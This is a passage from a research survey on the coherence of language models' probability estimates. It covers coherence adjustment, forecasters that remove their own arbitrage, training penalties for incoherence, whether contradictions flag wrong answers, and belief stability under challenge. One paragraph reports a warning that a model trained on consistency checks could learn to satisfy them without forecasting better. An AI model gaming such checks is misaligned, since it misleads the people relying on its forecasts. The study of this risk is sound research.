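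Hess and Levine also propose using coherence to read probabilities from activations. In *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, they start from a well-known probe by Collin Burns and colleagues, which learns from unlabeled pairs of statements. If the probe gives x to a statement and y to its negation, training minimizes

(x + y − 1)² + min(x, y)².

The first term is zero when the pair is coherent, and Hess and Levine show that it is twice the squared Euclidean distance to the nearest coherent pair. The second term pushes one of the two answers toward 0. Without it, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything.

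Writing the first term as a distance makes it easy to generalize. The probe could learn from a family of related statements, such as "A", "B", "A and B" and "A or B", each in several wordings, instead of just one statement and its negation. Training would penalize the distance from all these answers to the nearest coherent set. Hess and Levine also suggest using separate probes for different layers of the model and requiring them to agree. They expect the extra constraints to make it harder for a probe to learn something other than the model's view of the statement. The second term becomes harder to choose, because min(x, y) has no obvious equivalent for a longer list, and they offer several candidates.

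Hess and Levine propose this but don't test it on a language model. Their only experiment merges two simple rules for guessing a missing letter. For the word EM\*IL, one rule uses the two letters before the gap and favors E, with a probability of 0.39. The other uses the two letters after the gap and favors A, with a probability of 0.32. The merged probabilities correctly favor A. Across all the five-letter words in a list of common English words, the merged rules rank the right letter first about 34% of the time with one form of KL divergence and 33% with the other. Hess and Levine don't report how often each rule was right by itself, so the experiment doesn't show that merging helped.

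### A forecaster that removes its own arbitrage

The most direct test of coherence adjustment on real forecasts comes from Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They built a program called ArbitrageForecaster around GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. Given a question, the program does the following:

1. It has a language model write one or more logically related questions, such as the negation.
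2. It asks GPT-4o-mini for a separate forecast on each question.
3. It finds the coherent forecasts with which a trader could make the largest guaranteed profit against the original ones.
4. It returns the coherent forecast for the original question and discards the rest.

Paleka and colleagues calculate the trader's profit with a logarithmic rule, so the third step is coherence adjustment with KL divergence. For an event and its negation, this step averages the event's log-odds implied by the two estimates. If GPT-4o-mini gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, the program returns about 0.55 for the event.

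The program's forecasts aren't necessarily coherent with each other, because it adjusts each one using a different set of related questions. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. To answer the original question, the program combines the first two forecasts, which gives about 0.55. To answer the first paraphrase, it combines the second and third, which gives about 0.65.

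To reduce such conflicts, Paleka and colleagues ran the program on its own output, up to four levels deep. Applying all ten of their consistency checks once takes 49 calls to a language model per question, so four levels would take 49⁴ calls, or nearly six million, and cost about $2,500 per question. They therefore tested only three checks. One was that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, and another was that paraphrases get the same probability. The third was the law of total probability, the rule that the plant closure problem tested earlier, with some other relevant event B in place of the careful source. For this check, the program made up to four successive adjustments, each with a new event B, instead of running on its own output.

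The table shows results on questions based on news articles from summer 2024. Violations are measured as guaranteed profits under the logarithmic rule, so lower is better.

| Checks used for adjustment | Violation of those checks, before and after four rounds | Average violation of all ten checks | Brier score after one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
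| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003, 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

The program's forecasts improved on every check it used to adjust them. But adjusting for negation made the forecasts less coherent overall, because they did much worse on several other checks. The average violation of the rule P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B) rose from 0.062 to 0.131, and violations of the limits on the probability of "A and B" rose from 0.006 to 0.035. Adjusting for paraphrases made the forecasts slightly more coherent overall. Adjusting for total probability helped much more, and was the only method that lowered the average violation on all ten checks.

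The Brier score got worse with negation and somewhat better with paraphrases and total probability. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

The worse score after adjusting for negation doesn't contradict the accuracy theorem, because the theorem covers the total error for a question and its negation, while the program keeps only the forecast for the original question. With Euclidean adjustment, that forecast would be the average of the direct forecast and the one implied by the negation, so its squared error couldn't exceed the average of theirs. If the direct forecasts score 0.185 and the adjusted ones 0.204, the forecasts for the negated questions would have to score at least 0.223. This limit doesn't hold exactly when the program averages log-odds, but GPT-4o-mini was probably still worse at the negated questions, which made the combined forecasts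 less accurate than the direct ones.

The improvements in the other two cases may have little to do with coherence. Adjusting for paraphrases averages several forecasts of the same event, which tends to improve accuracy even when the averaging isn't meant to make the forecasts coherent. Four rounds of adjusting for total probability use 13 forecasts per question, although nearly all the improvement came in the first round, which uses four. To show that coherence caused the improvement, we would need to compare the program with a plain average of the same number of repeated forecasts. Paleka and colleagues suggest a different comparison, with a model that reasons about the related questions before it makes a forecast.

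### Direct and composed answers

Another way to get a coherent set is to keep the answers about the parts of a problem and calculate the answer about the whole. In the plant closure problem, the model's other answers imply a probability of closure, called the composed answer. Replacing the model's direct answer with the composed answer removes the contradiction. But like dividing by the sum, this doesn't find the nearest coherent set, so it isn't guaranteed to improve accuracy.

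In the battery problem described earlier, DeepSeek's composed answer was exactly right and its direct answer was wrong. Potash found that this was unusual, although the common advice to break a hard question into easier ones might lead us to expect composed answers to be better. The table gives the average distance from the correct probability in log-odds, over 130 comparisons per model.

| Model | Error of direct answer | Error of composed answer | Composed answer closer |
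|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.33 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.37 | 0.44 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.73 | 0.66 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 44% |

Composed answers had a lower average error for only three of the seven models, and by at most 0.07. The percentages may slightly understate how well composed answers did, because the more coherent models often gave nearly the same answer both ways, and an exact tie doesn't count as closer.

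The choice matters more when the two answers are far apart. Potash looked at cases where they differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, which is about 12 percentage points near a probability of 0.5. Gemini's composed answer was closer to the truth in 64% of its 25 cases, and Claude Haiku's in 28% of its 32. For Grok and GLM, the composed answer was closer in 50% of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus had too few such cases to tell which answer was more accurate.

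When DeepSeek's two answers disagreed, its composed answer was usually the worse one, mainly because it had misjudged the probability of the hidden fact (for example, that the source was careful). It was better at judging what would follow from that fact. Some of the measured error has nothing to do with reasoning, because many of the problems described the evidence only in words such as "usually". A model that takes "usually" to mean 70% will miss a correct answer based on 80%.

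These differences limit what any fixed correction can do. Euclidean adjustment uses a formula that spreads the disagreement across all the answers, regardless of which ones the model is good at. It would probably move Gemini's direct answers in the right direction but not far enough, and it would often move Claude Haiku's in the wrong direction. Giving the more reliable answers more weight, as Lindley and colleagues did with people's answers, would help. But finding out which answers are more reliable for each model requires test questions with known answers, and much of the appeal of coherence adjustment is that it doesn't need them.

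### Training models to be coherent

Developers could train a model to give coherent answers instead of correcting its answers afterward. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) proves that this can improve a model under certain assumptions. The paper calls a model coherent if the model gives the same distribution of answers to any two inputs that pose the same task, such as a question and its paraphrase. A model can meet this definition without obeying the rules of probability. For example, it could give 0.6 to both an event and its negation, however each is worded.

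Their method replaces the model with the nearest coherent one, where "nearest" means the smallest average Bregman divergence over the inputs it is likely to receive. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 for a question and 0.5 for an equally common paraphrase. Under squared distance, the nearest coherent model gives 0.7 for both. If an ideal model would give 0.8 for both, the total squared distance from the ideal falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Mohri and colleagues prove that the distance from the ideal always falls by at least the distance the model moved, which is 0.08 here. Their proof applies to whole models the same argument about triangles that proves the theorem for sets of answers.

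The proof assumes that the ideal model is coherent, which is reasonable only if the two inputs are the same task. If the paraphrase had subtly changed the question, so that 0.9 and 0.5 were both right, the correction would have introduced an error of 0.08. Mohri and colleagues also prove a version of the result for ideal models that are not perfectly coherent. They show that very restrictive assumptions are needed for a correction to improve a model under every distance measure in a broad family, so developers have to decide in advance what kind of accuracy they want.

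The proof also assumes that the set of available models is convex, meaning that any average of two available models is also available. The models that a neural network of a given size can represent don't generally form a convex set. Ordinary training also changes a network in small steps and may never reach the nearest coherent model. The proof therefore describes an ideal correction, and experiments are needed to test whether training for coherence approximates it.

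Dragonevskiy gives a reason to think that ordinary training alone won't make models coherent. Suppose that half the text a model learns from was written by people who assert some claim and half by people who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. The best predictor of this text will use style as a clue to what comes next. It might give the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question is in the first group's style and 0.3 when it is in the second's. These are correct predictions of what each group would write, but a user's style isn't evidence of whether the claim is true, so the two probabilities are inconsistent as estimates of the truth. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model is already doing what its training rewards.

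Some researchers have therefore added a penalty for incoherence to training. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a higher reward. The reward is lower when a bettor could make a guaranteed profit from the model's answers. The paper compares this with training a model to get a better Brier score on questions with known answers. The penalty produced more coherent answers, including on kinds of questions that weren't used in training.

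That comparison favors the penalty, but it measures coherence, which the penalty was designed to improve. Training on the Brier score rewards accuracy directly. Coherence and accuracy don't always improve together, so to learn which method gives more accurate probabilities, we would have to compare the two models' Brier scores on new questions. In their related work on measuring confidence, Matta and colleagues found that common ways of reducing calibration error left violations of the probability rules unchanged.

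When Dragonevskiy trained a model against a bettor that always found the most profitable trades, the profit available from statements and their negations fell about a hundredfold. But in half the runs, the model's answers stopped carrying any information. A penalty on incoherence alone allows this, because a model that gives 0.5 to every statement and every negation offers a bettor nothing to exploit. Projection avoids this problem by staying as close as possible to the original answers.

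When Dragonevskiy added a term that rewarded calibration, the models became coherent without becoming uninformative, and they did no worse on their tasks. Even without the bettor, the calibration term reduced the profit from negations by a factor of about 2.4, but the bettor produced the improvement in consistency between question formats.

A model that does no worse on a task has not necessarily become more accurate. Dragonevskiy proves that correcting answers to satisfy even some of the probability rules lowers their total squared error, and concludes that the penalty shouldn't conflict with accuracy once training has found the best possible model. These results don't establish whether a real training run will improve accuracy, or by how much. The penalty also doesn't correct confident mistakes that are already coherent.

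## Whether incoherence warns of a wrong answer

Even when coherence adjustment doesn't fix a mistake, incoherence could help someone find it. A user can notice that a model's answers contradict each other without knowing the outcome, and can then check them before relying on them. How useful this is depends on three separate claims. More coherent models may be more accurate, which would help people choose a model. A single model's coherent answers may be more accurate than its incoherent ones, which would help people decide which answers to trust. Incoherence may also reveal errors that the model's own confidence doesn't, which would justify asking the extra questions needed to detect it.

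### Comparing models

In the stock test, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between arbitrage profit and Brier score across the fifteen models. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ranking the models by coherence, which can be done without knowing the outcomes, therefore gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

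Part of this is automatic, because incoherence adds to the Brier score. Mistral Small 3.2 was 0.199 from coherence on average, measured by the largest change to any one probability. The Euclidean distance can't be smaller than that, so moving its answers to the nearest coherent ones would lower their total squared error by at least 0.04 per stock-day, or about 0.003 per event. For comparison, the Brier scores of all fifteen models span only 0.019.

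Some models may have seen the actual returns in training, but this probably explains little, because memorizing them would give a Brier score near 0 and no model scored below 0.197. Memorization also can't explain a similar pattern in the tests by Potash, which used invented plants, machines and news sources. Across those seven models, the average residual and the average error have a rank correlation of 0.79.

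Paleka and colleagues found that the correlation depends heavily on which rule of probability they checked. They tested forecasters built from eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions from prediction markets and questions based on news articles. The table shows the correlation between violations of each rule, measured as guaranteed profits, and the Brier score. A positive number means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

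| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
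| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything would break only three of these rules: the two product rules and the one that splits "A or B" into A and "B and not A". Those three have the highest correlations on the news questions. A forecaster can satisfy the other rules without knowing anything, which may be why they are less informative about accuracy.

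The exact figures are uncertain because there were few forecasters, and the highest of twenty correlations will be high partly by chance. The figures also depend on how violations are measured. Paleka and colleagues also used a second measure, which compares each violation with the random error expected from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by simulating events. On that measure, the correlation for total probability on market questions was 0.77, compared with 0.20 on the first.

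A more capable model will usually make better forecasts and contradict itself less, even if neither causes the other. Paleka and colleagues found that error rates on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had correlations with the Brier score of 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The correlations for incoherence across all ten rules together were not much higher, at 0.62 and 0.49. Measuring coherence may therefore add only a little to what we can learn from a standard exam.

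Differences in training cutoff also complicate the comparison. All the questions were about events after the models' training data ended, but a model with more recent data may beat a stronger model with older data just because it has more recent news. This could hide a real link between coherence and accuracy as easily as create a false one.

A better test of whether coherence itself matters is to change it while keeping the model the same. Paleka and colleagues did this with ArbitrageForecaster, which made forecasts more coherent on the rules it used to adjust them but not reliably more accurate. So coherence may help someone choose between existing models even if it is not a good target for improving them.

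### Comparing one model's answers

Someone who has already chosen a model needs to know which of its answers to doubt. Potash found that larger residuals went with larger errors in all seven models. The errors below are again average distances in log-odds from the correct probability, over the same 130 pairs of direct and composed answers per model.

| Model | Rank correlation of residual and error | Error when residual is at most 0.1 | Error when residual exceeds 0.5 | Pairs above 0.5 |
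|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 |

As Potash points out, some of this relation has to exist. Let e be the direct answer minus the truth, in log-odds, and f the composed answer minus the truth. The truth cancels when we subtract one from the other, so the residual is e − f, and by the triangle inequality

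|e − f| ≤ |e| + |f|.

If the residual is 0.8, the errors in the direct and composed answers add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. But all of the error may be in the composed answer, so a large residual doesn't guarantee any error in the direct answer, which is the one the user cares about. A small residual doesn't guarantee that either answer is right, because both can be wrong by the same amount.

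Some correlation would arise even if every problem were equally hard, so that the residual carried no information about difficulty. If the two errors were independent and followed the same bell curve, the size of the residual would have a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the size of the direct answer's error. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, perhaps because both answers rested on the same misreading, the rank correlation would fall to about 0.17. Potash's correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 are higher than both figures, so something else probably contributes.

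Differences in difficulty are a likely explanation for the correlation between residuals and errors. Of the 130 pairs, 50 came from problems that stated every probability and 80 from verbal problems, which used words such as "usually". Averaged over the models, the direct answer's error was 0.09 on the first kind and 0.69 on the second, and residuals were also larger on the second kind. Mixing the two produces a correlation even if residuals don't predict which verbal problems a model got wrong. A user could have predicted much of the difference in error by reading the question. A stricter test would calculate the correlation among verbal problems of the same type.

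### Two routes to one label

In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) studied the same issue with decisions that have a right answer. Joy tested Jev, the decision model discussed earlier, along with Laya, an open model with about 421 million parameters. Each model sorted 2,500 short texts from three collections. TREC contains factual questions with 50 types of answer, while CLINC150 and MASSIVE contain requests with 150 and 60 possible purposes, respectively.

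Each collection groups its labels into broad categories. For every text, Joy asked for the probabilities of all the labels directly, then for the probabilities of the categories, and then for the label probabilities within each category. Multiplying a category's probability by a label's probability within it gives a composed probability, which should equal the direct one.

In five of the six combinations of model and collection, the direct and composed probabilities disagreed more when the direct answer was wrong. The exception was Jev on TREC, where disagreement was slightly higher for right answers. Joy's counts also allow a more practical comparison between texts where the two routes chose the same label and texts where they chose different labels, which always implies incoherence.

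| Model and collection | Direct answers wrong overall | When the routes agreed | When the routes differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, TREC | 28% | 22% | 41% |
| Jev, CLINC150 | 9% | 5% | 19% |
| Jev, MASSIVE | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| Laya, TREC | 71% | 49% | 84% |
| Laya, CLINC150 | 77% | 13% | 86% |
| Laya, MASSIVE | 76% | 28% | 87% |

A disagreement made an error more likely in every case. But most of Jev's disagreements were false alarms. On CLINC150, its two routes chose different labels for 307 of 1,000 texts, and the direct answer was right for 250 of those 307.

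Many of these came from routing errors, in which the model gives the most probability to the wrong category. When a user asked for help paying an electricity bill, Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a direct probability of 1. But when asked for the category, it favored "utility" and gave "banking", the category that contains "pay bill", a probability of 0. The composed probability of "pay bill" was therefore also 0, and the composed answer was "calculator". In CLINC150, Jev chose the wrong category for 317 texts and the wrong label within the right category for 37.

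Laya often made the opposite mistake. When classifying the question of how far the service line is from the net in tennis, it gave "sport" a direct probability of 0.94 and "distance", the correct label, almost none. But it then gave the numeric category a probability of 0.97, which led to a composed probability of 0.95 for "distance". On CLINC150, using composed answers would have corrected 337 of Laya's mistakes and introduced 124, whereas for Jev it would have corrected 21 and introduced 250. The triangle inequality leads us to expect such mixed results, because disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong, but we need other evidence to tell which.

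The reasoning behind the answers could supply that evidence. Yuan and colleagues reconciled GPT-5.1's separate forecasts on related questions using both the probabilities and the written reasoning for each. This improved both consistency and accuracy, while the alternatives they tried improved one but worsened the other. The written reasoning would show, for example, that a forecast relied on an outdated poll, which a formula using only the probabilities could not detect.

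### Whether incoherence adds to confidence

A model's confidence is a much easier warning to obtain, because it takes one question instead of several. Measuring incoherence is worth the extra questions only if it reveals errors that confidence does not.

The detailed results from Matta and colleagues are more mixed than their conclusion that lowering calibration error leaves violations of the probability rules unchanged. Asking an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to think step by step lowered its calibration error by 22% and its violations of the product rule by 41%. A version of a larger Llama model trained on human feedback had a lower calibration error than the original but broke the product rule 15% more. Evidently, calibration and coherence can change separately.

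But these averages over many questions don't show that incoherence identifies individual errors. To show that, we would need to compare answers with the same confidence. For example, if a model gives two hundred answers a confidence of 0.9, we could check whether the incoherent ones are wrong more often. Researchers could also predict errors from confidence alone and see whether adding incoherence improves the predictions on new questions.

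The closest published comparison is in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, which divides a model's confidence in its answer by its total confidence in that answer and its rivals. On trivia questions, this total was higher on average when the answer was wrong, so incoherence gave some warning of error. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Confidence here means the model's probability of saying "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

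| Model and task | Confidence alone | Divided by total | Repeated sampling | Average of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.785 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trivia | 0.720 | 0.806 | 0.780 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trivia | 0.826 | 0.845 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B, trivia | 0.702 | 0.791 | 0.713 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1, harder facts | 0.644 | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, harder facts | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.748 | 0.762 |
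| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 0.625 | 0.681 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Gemma-3-4B, biographies | 0.683 | 0.726 | 0.787 | 0.793 |

In all eight cases, confidence divided by the total was better than confidence alone at separating right answers from wrong ones. Repeated sampling, which measures how often the same answer recurs, did better still in four cases. Averaging the two measures worked best in seven cases, which suggests that contradictions between rival answers and variation between repeated answers reveal partly different errors.

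The gain depends on correctly identifying which answers conflict. Two proposed rivals may be the same answer in different words, in which case high confidence in both is not a contradiction. The method uses a separate model to find such overlaps. Without that step, the score for Qwen3-8B on trivia fell to 0.778, below the 0.817 for confidence alone.

Joy's counts show that a good confidence score can be a better warning than incoherence. On CLINC150, 151 of Jev's direct answers had a confidence below 0.8, and 62 of those were wrong. Disagreement between the two routes flagged twice as many answers, of which 57 were wrong. For Laya, whose confidence was less reliable, disagreement was the more precise warning. On MASSIVE, 87% of the answers flagged by disagreement were wrong, compared with 81% of those with low confidence.

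Stated confidence can also be a weak baseline. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had four models answer questions, state their confidence and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Confidence predicted that decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A convincing test of incoherence as a warning of wrong answers should therefore also compare it with token probabilities and repeated sampling.

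### Errors without contradictions

A model that gives 0.5 to every event and its negation never breaks the negation rule, however little it knows. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, describe a similar problem in logical reasoning, where a model can avoid contradicting itself by refusing to say whether a statement follows. They propose measuring how far a model commits itself as well as how consistent it is. For probabilities, researchers can add questions on which 0.5 is incoherent, such as the "Armstrong or Aldrin" statement in the moon-landing example.

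Certainty is more dangerous, because a model that is sure of a false statement can be perfectly coherent. A memorized error can cause this problem on many questions. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia might give 0.95 to Sydney, 0.03 to Canberra and 0.98 to "Sydney or Canberra". These probabilities are coherent, and rewording the question would probably change them little. A question that draws on different knowledge, such as where the Australian parliament meets, is more likely to expose the error, but it would not do so if all the model's related beliefs were consistent with the error.

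A model that sees related questions together can make its answers consistent without correcting the error. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* therefore asks about each rival answer separately, much as spacing questions apart made coherence more informative in people. When the four small models instead listed several answers to a trivia question with a confidence for each, those confidences separated right from wrong answers less well, scoring 0.596 to 0.786, compared with 0.791 to 0.853 when the models were asked about each answer separately.

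### Training against incoherence

Training a model to be coherent could have a similar effect. Correct answers never conflict, so at present a model's answers are often coherent because it knows the subject. Training adds another way to be coherent, by making the answers fit together whether or not they are right.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. Contradictions appear in 120 of the wrong answers and 80 of the right ones. An answer with a contradiction is then wrong 60% of the time, and one without is wrong 10% of the time. Now suppose training removes 90% of the contradictions in both groups but corrects no errors. Contradictions remain in 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones, so an answer with a contradiction is still wrong 60% of the time. But 188 of the 200 wrong answers now have no contradiction, so an answer without one is wrong 19% of the time, close to the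 20% error rate for all answers.

This is an inference, not an experimental result. Matta and colleagues showed that penalizing guaranteed profits makes a model more coherent, but that doesn't establish whether its remaining contradictions still indicate errors. Training might also teach a model to consider related questions before it answers, which could correct mistakes as well as contradictions. Researchers could measure how well incoherence separates right from wrong answers before and after such training, on questions that the training didn't use.

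Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy consistency checks without forecasting better. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. They suggest having a second system search for checks that the model is likely to fail. Developers could also keep some checks out of training and use only those as warnings. But Matta and colleagues found that gains in coherence carried over to kinds of questions not used in training, so those checks might become less informative too.

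Even without special training, models can become so coherent that incoherence is little use as a warning of wrong answers. GPT-6.1 Sol had a residual above 0.5 in only 2 of Potash's 130 pairs, compared with 16 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but its average error was almost the same (0.34, compared with 0.37 for DeepSeek).

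## Whether incoherence signals an unstable belief

Unstable beliefs are one possible cause of incoherent answers, but a model can have either without the other. If instability were the usual cause, researchers could use incoherence to find the beliefs most likely to change.

### Three kinds of stability

A belief is stable under repetition if the model gives the same answer each time someone asks the same question. It is stable under irrelevant changes if rewording the question or adding an unrelated remark doesn't change the answer. It is stable in light of the model's other beliefs if the model would still hold it after considering them.

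If a model always gives a candidate a 0.7 chance of winning and a 0.6 chance of losing, its answers are stable but incoherent. GPT-OSS-120B came close to this in the stock test, where it almost always repeated its answers exactly. Answers can also be coherent but unstable, as when a model asked both questions in one request gives 0.7 and 0.3 on Monday, then 0.4 and 0.6 on Tuesday. An irrelevant remark could also cause such a change. Asking the questions separately can turn this instability into incoherence, while asking them together can hide it.

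A model may also have a settled opinion that it expresses inconsistently. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that calls an event 60% likely but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds, even though it should expect to profit. They found that such conflicts were much rarer in the most capable models. In weaker models, a single hidden quantity could sometimes explain the answers to different kinds of question, but the models seemed to use a different numerical scale to express it for each kind.

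A belief can be coherent but fragile, meaning that the model would drop it if it assumed something else it considers plausible. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a bridge will open this year and 0.5 that there will be a strike. It gives the opening 0.4 if there is a strike and 1 if there isn't. These answers are coherent, because 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. But if the model assumes a strike, which it considers as likely as not, it no longer expects the bridge to open. If it instead gave the opening 0.9 both with and without a strike, its overall answer of 0.7 would be incoherent, but it would expect the bridge to open either way.

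Coherence limits how fragile a belief can be. If the model gave the bridge a 0.7 probability of opening and were 95% sure of a strike, coherence would require its probability of the bridge opening given a strike to be at least 0.68, because the case without a strike can account for at most 0.05 of the 0.7.

### Measuring support from other beliefs

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed that a belief should remain probable when the believer assumes any other claim that she doesn't disbelieve. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) turned this all-or-nothing requirement into a score. In the paper's example, a model assigns the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. This makes its belief that Oslo is in Norway more fragile than its belief that Paris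 is in France.

Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the newest from March 2025, on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Some statements were true, some were false, and some were about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. For each statement, a probe used the model's activations to assign probabilities to "true", "false" and "neither" that summed to 1. The researchers counted the statement as believed, disbelieved or left open depending on which probability was highest.

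They then paired each believed statement P with every other statement x that the model didn't disbelieve. For each pair, they gave the model the sentence "Given x, P" and used a second probe to estimate the probability that this sentence was true. The stability of P is

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which P(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x).

The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among all the statements the model believes on that subject. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.56. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, believed 629 of the city statements and left 584 open, so Dies and colleagues tested each belief against 1,212 others. A belief that stayed above the threshold against 909 of them would score 0.75.

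In the typical model, a belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Different models also tended to agree on which beliefs were more fragile than their probabilities would predict. The correlations between models were modest, with medians from 0.23 to 0.31, but 99% were positive. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement could come from the shared statements and probing method instead of the models' beliefs.

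The way the second probe is trained makes this a serious possibility. Its training labels count "Given x, P" as true whenever P is true and x is not false, so every belief would score 1 if a model got every fact right and the probes worked perfectly. Most of the statements x are about other cities, medicines or words and have no bearing on P. A low score may therefore mean that irrelevant text disturbed the model's representation of P, or that the probe misread that representation, rather than that P conflicts with the model's other beliefs.

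### Almost never coherent, but usually close

Dies and colleagues also measured incoherence. The statements P, x and "Given x, P" each have three probabilities, which makes nine numbers per pair. The incoherence score is the root-mean-square distance between these nine numbers and the nearest coherent set.

At most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent for any model and subject. Yet the typical model's median distance from coherence was only 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. One reason exact coherence is rare is that it requires "Given x, P" to be no more likely to be false than P. If the first probe gives a believed statement a 0.01 probability of being false and the second gives "Given x, P" a 0.02 probability of being false, the pair is slightly incoherent.

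Under these rules, a large loss of support implies incoherence. If x has a 0.02 probability of being false, the coherent probability of "Given x, P" can be at most 0.02 lower than the probability of P. A belief that falls from 0.9 to 0.4 is therefore incoherent as well as fragile. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 is also incoherent, but it leaves the belief above the threshold, so its stability score doesn't change.

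The small median distances don't rule out many large falls, because a median doesn't depend on how far the worst pairs are from coherence. In the typical model, about 29% of pairs about medicines fell to the threshold or below. Each distance also covers only one pair, so these distances could miss contradictions among three or more beliefs.

### Whether fragile beliefs change under pressure

To test whether the stability score predicts behavior, Dies and colleagues matched beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times without giving any reason to think it was wrong. One challenge was "Hmm, I'm not sure that's right. Can you double-check?"

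They recorded the probability of the model's original answer after each of three challenges and measured movement as the average size of the changes. If the probability went from 0.95 to 0.70, then 0.80, then 0.60, the changes would be 0.25, 0.10 and 0.20, which average about 0.18. Increases in probability count as movement, as well as decreases.

The table compares the more fragile belief in each matched pair with the more stable one. The last column counts the models whose 95% interval for the difference in movement was entirely above zero.

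| Subject | Average stability, typical model | Models in which fragile beliefs moved more | Median difference in movement | Intervals above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.88 | 10 of 12 | 0.011 | 4 |
| Uses of medicines | 0.71 | 10 of 12 | 0.026 | 4 |
| Word definitions | 0.74 | 10 of 12 | 0.022 | 3 |

Fragile beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but only 11 intervals were entirely positive. One was entirely negative, and the other 24 included zero. If stability made no difference, we would expect only about one entirely positive interval, so there is probably a real effect, but it is usually small and wasn't visible in every model.

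This experiment tests the stability score, not incoherence distance. Dies and colleagues didn't compare beliefs near coherence with beliefs far from it, so their results don't show that incoherence predicts which answers will change. Researchers could test this by matching beliefs on their probability, as in this experiment, and then comparing those with small and large incoherence distances.

The results also depend on how Dies and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities. In a second method, they gave the model "x and P" and calculated the conditional probability from a probe's estimates for the two statements together. This method ranked beliefs in a similar order, with median correlations from 0.71 to 0.81, but gave most of them a stability close to 1. Fragile beliefs moved more in 26 of the 36 combinations, compared with 30 under the first method. Changing "x and P" to "P and x"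 also changed the scores. When they used different probes with the first method, one gave similar results, while a simpler one found more incoherence and a weaker link with behavior. The ranking of beliefs within one model is therefore more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

### How beliefs respond to evidence

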